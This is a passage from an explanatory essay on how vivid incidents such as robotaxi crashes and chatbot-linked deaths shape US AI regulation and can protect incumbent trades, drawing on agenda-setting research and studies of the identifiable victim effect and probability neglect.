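# How single vivid incidents shape AI regulation and protect established trades

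## Incidents, risk data and incumbents: the basic ideas

New rules on artificial intelligence in the United States often follow a particular event, such as a crash, a death or a scandal. Political scientists call it a focusing event if it is sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time. The resulting rule may make people safer, but it may also keep an AI product out of a market where drivers, doctors or lawyers already earn their living. Members of those trades sometimes campaign for such rules.

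With driverless cars, the political response to one incident contrasts with the response to safety statistics. On 27 October 2025 a robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, killed a cat called KitKat in San Francisco, and eight days later a city supervisor, Jackie Fielder, introduced a resolution urging state leaders to let counties vote on whether to admit driverless cars, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had, and an outside study also found a much lower crash rate, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Yet a bill on driverless cars in Illinois had stalled by November 2026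 while rideshare drivers warned of lost jobs, as Shepherd (2026) reported in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Fielder's resolution was a request to the state and changed no law, and a bill can stall for reasons unrelated to crash statistics. California's vehicle agency also expanded Waymo's permitted territory less than four weeks after the cat's death. Still, a death has a date, a place and a name, so people notice if a politician says nothing about it that week, whereas a dataset grows a little every day and no one has to respond to it on any particular day.

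### Two products

A driverless car is one in which software does all the driving, with no person at the wheel ready to take over. California issues separate permits for testing with a human driver aboard, testing without one, and deploying cars to the public. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, thirty-six companies had a permit to test with a driver and six had a permit to test without one. Cars that steer and brake for themselves but still need a human operator are not driverless under this definition, though news reports often confuse the two.

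A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product designed or used for continuing personal or emotional relationships. Because the definition includes use, a general-purpose assistant becomes a companion for someone who returns to it every night to talk about being lonely, whatever its maker intended. Unlike harm from a car crash, which happens at one moment and leaves physical traces, harm linked to a chatbot may build up over weeks of conversation and come about through the user's own acts, so people can disagree about whether the chatbot caused it at all.

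### Incidents, exposure and rates

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that resulted in real-world harm (a harm event) or could have done so but did not (a near miss). They found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and offer theirs as a working one. They call a software flaw that has not yet led to such an event an issue, not an incident.

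Near misses can also prompt regulators to act. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. Waymo said they injured nobody and hit nothing, but the state cited the event when it restricted the company (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

An incident also doesn't have to be the machine's fault. Waymo's cars were in 186 crashes in Los Angeles County between January and early October 2026, and the robotaxi was standing still in 82 of them (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). The count includes a crash in which a truck ran into the back of a robotaxi that was waiting for a green light.

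A count means little without exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur. For cars the usual unit is miles driven; for chatbots it could be conversations held or people using the product. Dividing the number of incidents by the exposure gives the rate. An invented example shows how far the two can part:

- Year 1: 100 crashes in 10 million miles, or 10 per million miles.
- Year 2: 200 crashes in 40 million miles, or 5 per million miles.

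The number of crashes has doubled, but the crash rate has halved because exposure has quadrupled. Someone who follows the local news hears of twice as many crashes, even though a passenger's risk on a trip of a given length has halved. Whether the city as a whole is safer depends on how people would otherwise have travelled those extra 30 million miles, which neither the count nor the rate shows.

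Something similar happened in Los Angeles County. Enrico reports 69 Waymo crashes there in 2024 and 219 in 2025, and a crash rate that fell from 57 to under 6 per million miles between 2023 and 2026. The periods differ, so dividing one set of figures by the other would be misleading, but the number of crashes clearly rose while the rate fell. Headlines could accurately have said either that crashes had tripled or that the crash rate had fallen sharply.

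Aggregate risk data measure how often harm occurs across all use of a system, compared with a baseline such as human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for its human benchmark, which is 82 per cent fewer. Such a comparison is less reliable when the two sides are measured differently. A driverless-car company must report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, however slight, while most figures on human drivers include only crashes serious enough for a police report.

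Exposure figures are also easier to get for some technologies than for others. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that companies covered more than 9 million miles under testing permits in the year to November 2025. For a chatbot, the company that runs it holds the count of conversations, so an outsider who learns of a death connected with the chatbot may be unable to calculate a rate of deaths per conversation.

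### Incumbents and licences

An incumbent is a worker, profession or company already established in a market that a new AI product could enter. Taxi and rideshare drivers are incumbents relative to driverless cars, as are therapists, doctors and lawyers relative to chatbots that give advice. An AI company can also become an incumbent. For example, a robotaxi firm that already has its permits is an incumbent relative to the next firm that applies.

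Occupational licensing laws protect some incumbents before any AI product arrives. An occupational licence is state permission that a person must have to practise a trade or profession lawfully. Licensing is stricter than registration, which only requires practitioners to file some details with the government, and certification, which reserves a title but lets anyone do the work. According to *Occupational Licensing* (Klein, 2022), a law student's article that argues for deregulation, about 5 per cent of American workers needed a licence in the 1950s and nearly 30 per cent did by 2008.

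Unauthorised practice means doing work that the law reserves for licence holders without having a licence, so much depends on how broadly a state defines the reserved work. Klein gives the example of Ndioba Niang, who braided hair in Missouri, where the cosmetology board had classed African-style braiding as cosmetology or barbering. To braid lawfully, Niang would have needed 1,500 hours at a cosmetology school or 1,000 at a barber school, at an average cost of more than $10,000, and neither curriculum had anything to do with braiding. Niang sued and lost. In 2018 the Missouri legislature replaced the requirement for braiders with a $20 registration fee, a training video of four to six hours and inspections. Whether a chatbot that comments on a rash or a lease is practising medicine or law likewise depends on how broadly the state defines that work.

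Incumbent protection is a rule's effect of shielding those already in a trade from competition, whether or not anyone intended it. Economists can look for this effect in the number of newcomers, prices and earnings. Klein cites estimates that licensing raises profits within an industry by 10 to 18 per cent or more. Showing that protection was the motive requires other evidence. Klein thinks the motive is usually plain, and points to boards that raise the pass mark of their exams when market conditions change, and to new entry requirements that exempt everyone already in the trade. Concern for customers does not explain either practice well. But Klein also cites economic historians who found that the first wave of American licensing was better explained by medicine and engineering having become so specialised that customers could no longer tell a competent practitioner from a quack.

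Public statements do not settle the matter either. The Illinois rideshare drivers talked openly about jobs. Tony Delorio, who heads a local branch of the Teamsters, a union with many drivers, appeared at a press conference after KitKat's death, and the remarks Mission Local quoted were about children and local control of the streets. Delorio may have been sincere, but a county vote to keep robotaxis out would protect drivers' work even if every voter were thinking only of safety.

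### Who makes the rules

No single body regulates AI in the United States. States hold most of the power over driverless cars, and California divides it between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which vehicles may drive themselves and where, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service. When the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory in November 2025, the company still needed a separate permit to charge for rides in the new areas, according to heise's *Autonomous Cars*. Its planned San Diego service was also waiting for the commission, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In a letter of 14 August 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, the commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle that the DMV had already cleared.

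An agency that grants a permit can also restrict or revoke it, far faster than a legislature can pass a law. Cruise, once a rival of Waymo, lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

State legislatures write the statutes that give agencies their powers, and they can open a market or keep it closed, so states differ widely. In late 2026, Illinois was still considering a pilot programme. Texas already had robotaxis on its roads and, after cars had blocked first responders, was tightening its rules to require a licence and an emergency response plan for each fleet, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Cities in California have little say, so Fielder could only make a request to the state.

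Licensing boards are state bodies too, but most of their members come from the trade they regulate. Missouri law reserved nine of the eleven seats on its cosmetology board for licensed cosmetologists, barbers and school owners. According to Klein, boards often set the entry requirements, run the exams and prosecute unauthorised practice. Their members have the expertise for this work but also a financial interest in the outcome.

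At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires driverless-car companies to report crashes, and can investigate and order corrections. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into Waymo after one of its cars hit a child near a school, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The National Transportation Safety Board also investigates accidents but, as Wei and Heim note, has no regulatory authority. Congress could set national rules, and in July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for nationwide standards on how driverless cars behave around emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*,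 described the bill as a response to recent Waymo incidents.

Courts hear claims for damages after someone has been harmed, and they decide whether rules are lawful. They rarely strike down licensing rules. The federal appeals court in Niang's case called the fit between the requirement and the state's interest "imperfect" but upheld the requirement. Courts have been stricter with licensing boards. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board made up mostly of market participants has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

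No agency like the DMV oversees chatbots, and a company can generally release one without a permit. Chatbot incidents therefore tend to go to legislatures, courts and, where the advice resembles a licensed profession's work, licensing boards. Reporting duties are recent. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. Wei and Heim found only three other jurisdictions with a reporting mandate specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union and South Korea.

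### From incident to rule

The path from an event to its effects has six stages: incident, attention, interpretation, coalition, rule and consequence. Most incidents never attract attention. When one does, people can interpret it in different ways. They may blame the same crash on a software fault or a lack of local control, or take it as proof that machines should not drive. People who share an interpretation, or who want the same rule for different reasons, then form a coalition, which incumbents may join or lead. A body with the power to act adopts a rule. The rule affects safety and competition, and its effects may differ from what its backers promised.

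The freeway ban shows that regulators don't always need a coalition behind them to act after an incident. Waymo cars entered a construction zone, and a driver's video of a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break spread on social media. The California DMV interpreted the construction-zone events as "recurring incursions" and changed Waymo's permit, which it already had the power to do. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market where it used them. Drivers may have gained from that, but the DMV could have acted without any lobbying by them.

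A rule passes the counterfactual test if, had it been in force, it would have prevented the incident used to justify it. The freeway ban passes because a car barred from Highway 101 cannot enter a closure on it. A law giving counties a vote would have saved KitKat only if San Francisco had then voted to remove the cars, or had won safety conditions that changed how the car pulled away that night. Standards for emergency scenes might keep a robotaxi out of a fire engine's way, but they would not protect a child who steps into the road outside a school.

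A rule can pass the test and still be a bad rule. A ban on all cars, for example, would pass for every car crash. A rule that fails may still be worth having if the incident drew attention to another danger that the rule does reduce. But its supporters then need a different argument from the one they began with, and there is some reason to ask what else they stood to gain. The test also leaves out the risks of whatever replaces what a rule forbids. Passengers who can no longer take a robotaxi on the freeway may take surface streets or ride with a human driver, and those trips have risks too. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers does not show which risk is greater, because its benchmarks exclude freeways.

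## How an event reaches the political agenda

A legislature or an agency can work on only a few issues at a time. Political scientists use the term "agenda" for the issues that officials are seriously considering at a given moment. Most incidents never get an issue onto the agenda. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the best-known account of how issues get there, drew on interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy in the United States.

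### Three streams and a window

Kingdon described three streams of activity that run mostly independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with. Traffic deaths, for example, are a condition that most people tolerate most of the time. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. Kingdon compared this stream to a primeval soup in which most ideas die. The survivors tend to be those that look workable, affordable and acceptable to decision-makers. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

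A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide. Somebody still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called a person or group that does this a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs promote a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to, so the solution often comes first. For example, SB 915, a 2024 California bill to give cities power over driverless cars, came before the complaints about KitKat's death.

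A problem can open a policy window when an indicator changes, such as the unemployment rate or the crime rate, or when a focusing event happens. Kingdon thought that indicators usually need a push from something else before people in government notice them. This helps explain why Waymo's safety figures have had so little political effect. Supporters of driverless cars can also point to the people whom human drivers kill, but those deaths are a familiar condition.

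The USA PATRIOT Act shows how an event can help existing proposals become law. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Birkland (2019) writes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that many if not most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after they happened, so Congress chose its remedy before anyone had formally established what went wrong.

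An issue can reach the agenda without becoming law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a later version of Kingdon's model with two windows. In the agenda window, policy entrepreneurs join a problem to a solution and produce a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal has to get past vetoes and organised opponents and win enough party votes. By then, an incident that helped in the agenda window may be months old.

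### Which events count

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and even the personal experiences of policymakers. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of the rising cost of medicine without any particular incident involving one.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, defined "potential focusing events" in 1997 so that researchers could count them. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, such an event is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and affects, or could affect, a particular place or community of interest. The public learns of it as soon as policymakers do, which makes it harder for officials and companies to settle the matter among themselves. The event is called "potential" because nobody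 can tell in advance how much attention it will attract.

A robotaxi crash on a city street fits this definition well, but harm linked to a chatbot often doesn't, because it may become public only when a family sues. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense either. It profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. They also found no sharp line between events and indicators, because the figures themselves can come as a shock when cases pile up within months, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Several lawsuits over chatbots in quick succession could plausibly have the same effect.

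In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland measured how much the agenda grew around each event. The measures of an event's size included the number of people killed and the value of the property destroyed, and its scope was the number of people it might reasonably affect. Birkland looked for effects over the following two years. The book also compared who testified before congressional committees, and here two industrial accidents produced opposite patterns:

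- After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified more often than before and named particular spills. Oil companies' representatives testified less often, and when they came they talked about oil spills in general.
- After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the nuclear industry was much readier to appear. The accident had done no visible damage and by all accounts had killed nobody, so the industry could present it as proof that its layers of safety equipment worked.

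Size alone therefore does not determine who mobilises. Birkland's 1998 follow-up study, as Signé summarises it, found that whether an event opens a policy window depends largely on whether the public already cares about the field, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Incumbents often meet the last condition. When a robotaxi hits someone, a drivers' union already has members, an office and a press contact, while future robotaxi passengers have no organisation.

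### What an event changes

Birkland's early work assumed that an event makes a problem clearer because people investigate what happened, learn the cause and narrow the range of remedies. The 2019 paper, a conference draft, withdraws much of this. The attention an event brings need not produce new information, and large events become symbols that each group can interpret in its own way.

One of the paper's cases is the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, after which politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security, because it had little power over the content of entertainment or the running of schools, and the gun lobby blocked stricter gun laws. Birkland expects this pattern to be common. Many ideas appear in the first days, and most are then dropped because they are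 unconstitutional, unpopular or outside the powers of whoever has to act. The California DMV likewise responded to Waymo's construction-zone incidents by changing a permit, which it had the power to do.

Policymakers do not reliably learn from an event. The aviation security measures that followed September 2001 went far beyond passenger screening and cockpit doors, the weaknesses the hijackers had used, and specialists already knew most of the ideas. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law does not in itself show learning, because many such laws only give existing programmes more money.

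In Birkland's revised view, events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend. The Exxon Valdez spill broke a years-long deadlock in Congress over liability and prevention, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Three Mile Island looks more like an event that sped up a trend. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the accident that many people believe ended the building of nuclear plants there.

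Baumgartner and Jones explain such collapses with the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy in a field stays much the same for long periods and then changes suddenly. The stability comes from what they call a policy monopoly, a settled arrangement that controls how people understand an issue and who gets to decide it. For nuclear power, the monopoly consisted of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting the technology, and a single joint committee of Congress. Once the public image of nuclear power changed from cheap energy to danger, other committees took up the issue and a new regulator replaced the commission. On this theory, an event has the most effect when a monopoly is already weak. A licensing board that defines its trade's work and decides who may do it comes close to being a policy monopoly, whereas AI in general has had no such settled arrangement to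 overturn.

Birkland bases the revision on three cases chosen to illustrate an argument and presents its main claims as hypotheses for later testing. The revision is most persuasive on Three Mile Island, where the dates rule out the simple version of the popular story. The Exxon Valdez case is harder to judge because Congress might have passed an oil spill law in the 1990s anyway, and a single case cannot show how much sooner the spill made it happen.

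### How attention rises and fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs gave the classic description of public attention, a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage a problem exists, but few people outside the field care about it. The second stage is "alarmed discovery", when people are also enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They then realise what a solution would cost, and their interest gradually declines. For a long time after that, the issue gets only occasional notice. Birkland disagrees with Downs about what remains afterwards, because a law passed during the second stage can stay in force for decades.

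The cycle affects when each side acts. People who want change have to put forward their proposals while the public is still alarmed. Their opponents can ask for more study, call it indecent to exploit a tragedy, and wait for the public to recognize the costs. A request for more study may also be sincere, and it may be right when the cause of an incident is unclear.

Most incidents do not reach the stage of alarmed discovery, and the news media have much influence over which ones do. In *Catching fire in the news*, Boydstun, Laufer and colleagues (2026) studied media storms, sudden surges of heavy coverage that last at least a week. To count as a storm, a story's coverage in five large American newspapers had to rise by at least 150 per cent in a week and reach 100 articles. The researchers confirmed 75 storms and, for 43 of them, found a similar event that had not caused one. In one pair,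 from June 2023, the loss of the Titan submersible with five people aboard set off a storm, while the sinking of a migrant boat off Greece with hundreds aboard did not.

Every storm in the comparison had high levels of what the researchers call heat (a newsworthy event, preferably with pictures), fuel (an issue already on people's minds) and oxygen (room in the news, and politicians, campaigners or celebrities who spread the story). Each event that did not set off a storm was weak in at least one of the three. The researchers rated these qualities themselves, after the fact, and they do not offer the model as a way to predict storms. Even so, the comparison suggests that coverage does not simply follow the amount of harm, and so do their figures on killings by the American police. The *New York Times* averaged just over 100 articles a year on the subject in the decade before 2014 and printed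 705 in 2014, the year an officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. According to the available data, the police killed more than a thousand people in every year.

Repeated events can increase or reduce attention to a problem. Kingdon noticed that all the transport experts who brought up air crashes in interviews did so in 1979, after two large crashes less than a year apart. A second accident suggests a trend, while the first alone could be dismissed as a fluke. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, but accumulated experience did. Birkland suspects, however, that events stop focusing attention at all if they become frequent.

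*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study whose abstract appeared in May 2026, found some sign of such dulling. It compares Google searches for eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and reports significantly less public attention in both later groups. It suggests that the cause is a general flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation, rather than tiredness with hurricanes. Six storms per group is a small sample, given how much hurricanes differ in strength and in where they land. If this explanation is right, an AI incident now needs to be more striking than it would have needed to be in 2019 to get the same attention.

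### Events that led nowhere

Birkland admits that researchers can identify an event as focusing only after the agenda has changed. This makes it easy to overestimate how powerful incidents are. Suppose that a hundred serious incidents happen and that laws follow five of them. Someone who studies only the five laws will find an incident behind each one and may conclude that incidents produce laws, because the 95 incidents that led to no law are left out. Researchers call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome they are supposed to explain. Some of the five laws might also have passed without an incident.

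*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compares how firearm legislation changed in American states that had a mass shooting with how it changed in all the others. Its data cover the fifty states from 1990 to 2014 and include more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws. Poliquin reports that legislatures considered 15 per cent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting. Yet mass shootings caused only about 0.1 per cent of firearm deaths in the United States from 1989 to 2014 (940 of 856,897), according to slides by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra.

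The shootings moved the agenda far more than their share of deaths would suggest, but their effect on the law depended on which party controlled the legislature. Luca and colleagues found that in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the following year. They found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on enacted laws where Democrats controlled the legislature. Researchers writing in ProMarket analysed votes on more than 15,000 firearm bills from 2011 to 2022 and found that lawmakers rarely switch sides after school shootings. Both results fit Kingdon's account, with the shooting opening a window for the majority to pass what it already favoured.

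Guns are an unusually partisan subject in America, and AI has been much less so, which limits how far research on gun laws applies to AI. But that research separates three claims that people often treat as one: that an incident raises attention, that it leads to a law, and that the law is the one the victims' families wanted.

### Incidents on the AI agenda

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that harmful events were rarely mentioned in 63 documents the federal government had listed as key to its AI strategy. The documents date from 2016 to 2020, and Schiff coded some 2,300 pages of them by paragraph. Forty mentioned at least one event that Schiff calls traditional, such as a technical advance, a foreign military programme or a computer's success at a game, while only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing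 events in the documents were traditional, although the period included fatal crashes of partly and fully automated cars and well-publicised scandals over biased software.

Schiff's definition is deliberately wider than Birkland's, and most of those traditional events would not count as focusing events under Birkland's. The documents also came mainly from the executive branch, and Schiff acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in agency reports. One person did all the coding. The study shows that incidents played little part in the government's stated reasons for its AI strategy, but it does not examine their effect on state legislatures or the DMV.

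The first large increase in AI bills followed a product launch, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, rather than a disaster. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, an increase of 440 per cent in a year, and enacted 14 of them. The VCU Wilder School, which evidently counts differently, reports 132 state bills for 2023 and 470 for 2024. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. The launch was sudden and widely known at once, though it hurt no one, and in this it resembles Kingdon's CAT scanner. The timing suggests that the launch contributed to the increase but doesn't prove it, since rapid progress in AI would have given legislators reasons to act in any case.

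An issue can also reach the political agenda because specialists press it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary findings from Swedish newspaper opinion pieces that academics were steering the debate on AI while politicians stayed relatively quiet. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) attributes the early openings for AI laws in the American states between 2019 and 2022 to the newness of the subject. Neither party had a fixed position on AI, so policy entrepreneurs could attach a bill to whichever field was politically easiest. The study surveyed 129 legislative offices and followed the debates over four regulatory measures. All four became law, so the case studies cannot show whether bills that failed had the same advantages.

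*In the metaverse, politicians can hear you scream* (2026) offers more direct evidence on scandals. In a survey experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, some participants read news coverage of the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, when a political consultancy was found to have harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. In all four countries, reading the coverage increased support for regulating technology companies and made the issue seem more important, partly by making people angry. Because participants were chosen at random to read the coverage, the experiment can show cause and effect, which counts of bills cannot. But it measures opinions, and legislators may not respond to them. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff in which public attention to AI on social media influenced attention in Congress only when people were discussing the economy, and discussion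 of AI ethics had no such effect.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tests whether 17 events, three of them fatal crashes, changed the number of reported incidents with self-driving vehicles. The results for the first death linked to Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, and for the death caused by an Uber test car in 2018 were far from statistically significant. The paper suggests that companies react so fast, as Uber did when it suspended testing within nine days, that the effects of the shock and the response cancel out in the data. A real effect could also have gone undetected because there were so few deaths to study. The paper counts incident reports and does not measure whether the events led to bills or hearings.

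None of these studies starts with AI incidents and counts the bills that followed, as Luca and colleagues did for shootings. The change in state legislatures in 2026 shows why such a study is needed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), states turned towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, with more agreement between the parties than the year before. Deaths of young chatbot users may explain the interest in child safety. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 could also explain it, because the order listed child safety among the subjects on which the federal government should leave state laws alone, which made it a safer subject for a bill. Tech Policy Press thinks the topic would probably have drawn attention without the order. One way to find out would be to compare states that had an incident with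 states that had none, but this works less well for chatbots than for shootings, because the same product is on sale in every state and legislators everywhere read about the same death.

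## Why one victim can count for more than a statistic

News coverage and ready-made bills help carry an incident to legislators, but they don't explain why the public would respond more strongly to one death than to a table of crash rates. Psychologists and legal scholars have proposed several explanations. People often lump four of them together, although their predictions differ:

| Mechanism | What people do | What it predicts |
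|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim effect | Help a particular person more than unspecified people with the same need | The response weakens when the same harm appears as a figure |
| Availability heuristic | Judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | Heavy coverage raises estimates of the risk, and accurate figures can correct them |
| Probability neglect | React to how bad an outcome is and largely ignore how likely it is | Accurate figures make little difference, even to people who believe them |
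| Availability cascade | Adopt or repeat a belief because others express it | Alarm grows without new evidence, and some who join in have private doubts |

Anger at KitKat's death could have come from affection for one particular cat or from a belief that robotaxis often run over animals. Some people may have been too upset to ask how often it happens, and others may have become angry because their neighbours were. These explanations can all be true at once. Publishing crash rates directly addresses only the mistaken belief about frequency.

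### Sympathy for one victim

In 1987, the public sent more than $700,000 after Jessica McClure, a small child, fell into a well in Texas. Small and Loewenstein (2003) note in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that spending this sum on preventive health care could potentially have saved hundreds of children. But donors who see a victim's name and photograph also learn the victim's age and sex, and may be responding to those details. Small and Loewenstein therefore tested whether it matters that a victim has already been determined, even if donors learn nothing about that person.

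In a laboratory experiment, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Those who kept theirs could give some to a student who had lost the money, identified only by a number. Students who drew that number before choosing how much to give gave an average of $3.42, compared with $2.12 for those who chose the amount first.

In the second experiment, researchers in public places around Pittsburgh paid 234 people $5 each for an unrelated survey and then asked them to donate to a house for a needy family. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one. Nobody learned which family it was. Average donations were $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not. Small and Loewenstein suspected that people find a determined victim easier to imagine, but their follow-up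 questions to another 42 students did not support this, and they left the cause open.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, used a stronger contrast. They gave 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each and a donation request from Save the Children. One version had a picture and short description of a little girl, and the other had facts about hunger in Africa. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Those who hadn't read the lesson gave an average of $2.83 to the girl and $1.17 in response to the facts. Those who had read it gave only $1.36 to the girl and about the same as the other group in response to the facts, $1.26.

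If politics worked the same way, teaching voters about this bias would make them care less about the person a robotaxi hit, without making them care more about the people human drivers hit. Also, if driverless cars do prevent deaths, nobody will know which people they saved, so those people will remain a statistic.

A culprit can be identifiable too. Small and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which people felt more anger towards an identified wrongdoer than an unidentified one, and punished them more. Thousands of drivers cause ordinary road deaths, but when a robotaxi crashes, people can identify one company from the name on the car.

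### What the replications found

The effect looks much smaller once researchers pool the experiments. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. Squared, that means identification accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect appeared reliable mainly in cases such as a request for money for a single photographed child who was poor and bore little responsibility for the need.

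Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) then repeated the Save the Children experiment in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results, and they found no effect. FORRT, a project that keeps a register of replications, reports in *Sympathy and callousness* their estimate that identification explained 0.0 per cent of the variation, and at most about 0.3 per cent given the margin of error. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies that Lee and Feeley had pooled. After they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones, the average correlation fell to .002.

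Related findings have also failed to replicate. In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that a single sick child with a name and face attracted more help than a group of eight. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, they found no such advantage. Participants did offer less when the children were Russian than when they were American, so who the victim is can matter even if giving the victim a name and face does not. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, a review of research on charitable giving also found that the identifiable victim effect failed, including in field experiments.

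The claim that a name and a face reliably make people more generous is weakly supported, because the effect mostly disappears in large samples. The same weakness applies to any explanation of an AI law that assumes people respond to individuals and not to numbers.

But these experiments measured small donations, some of them hypothetical, which may not predict how people vote. The participants in both groups had also agreed to read something, so the experiments did not measure how many people each appeal would normally reach. In politics, much of the difference comes from that reach, even when two appeals work equally well on the people who read them. A newspaper will report a death on its front page but may never mention a slight fall in the crash rate since the last quarter.

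Legislators also respond to pressure and evidence, as well as to their own sympathy. A bereaved family can hire a lawyer, testify at a hearing and return the following year. A lawsuit can uncover chat logs or vehicle data that a committee can use to ask a company specific questions. One victim could therefore greatly influence a bill even if the identifiable victim effect is zero. However, this explanation depends on media coverage and organisation, and it needs evidence from legislatures.

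### How often, and how bad

The availability heuristic has held up better in replication. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often first or third in English words. K is more common in the third position, but people tended to choose the first because words that begin with K are easier to think of. About 2,900 participants in a later replication made the same mistake, according to FORRT's *Availability*.

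It is less certain that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk in this way. Psychologists have long cited a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues as evidence that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes because the media report them so much. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have since found that deaths among people's own acquaintances affect their sense of risk more than coverage does, according to a university press release (Becker, 2024). This finding may not carry over to AI, because very few people know anyone injured by a robotaxi and so have little besides the news to go on.

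Someone who overestimates a risk for this reason has made a factual error, and figures can correct it. Probability neglect is harder to correct. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they pay far too little attention to its likelihood. The clearest demonstration comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that might cost them $20, and asked others about one that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

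- $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.
- $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of the shock, and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

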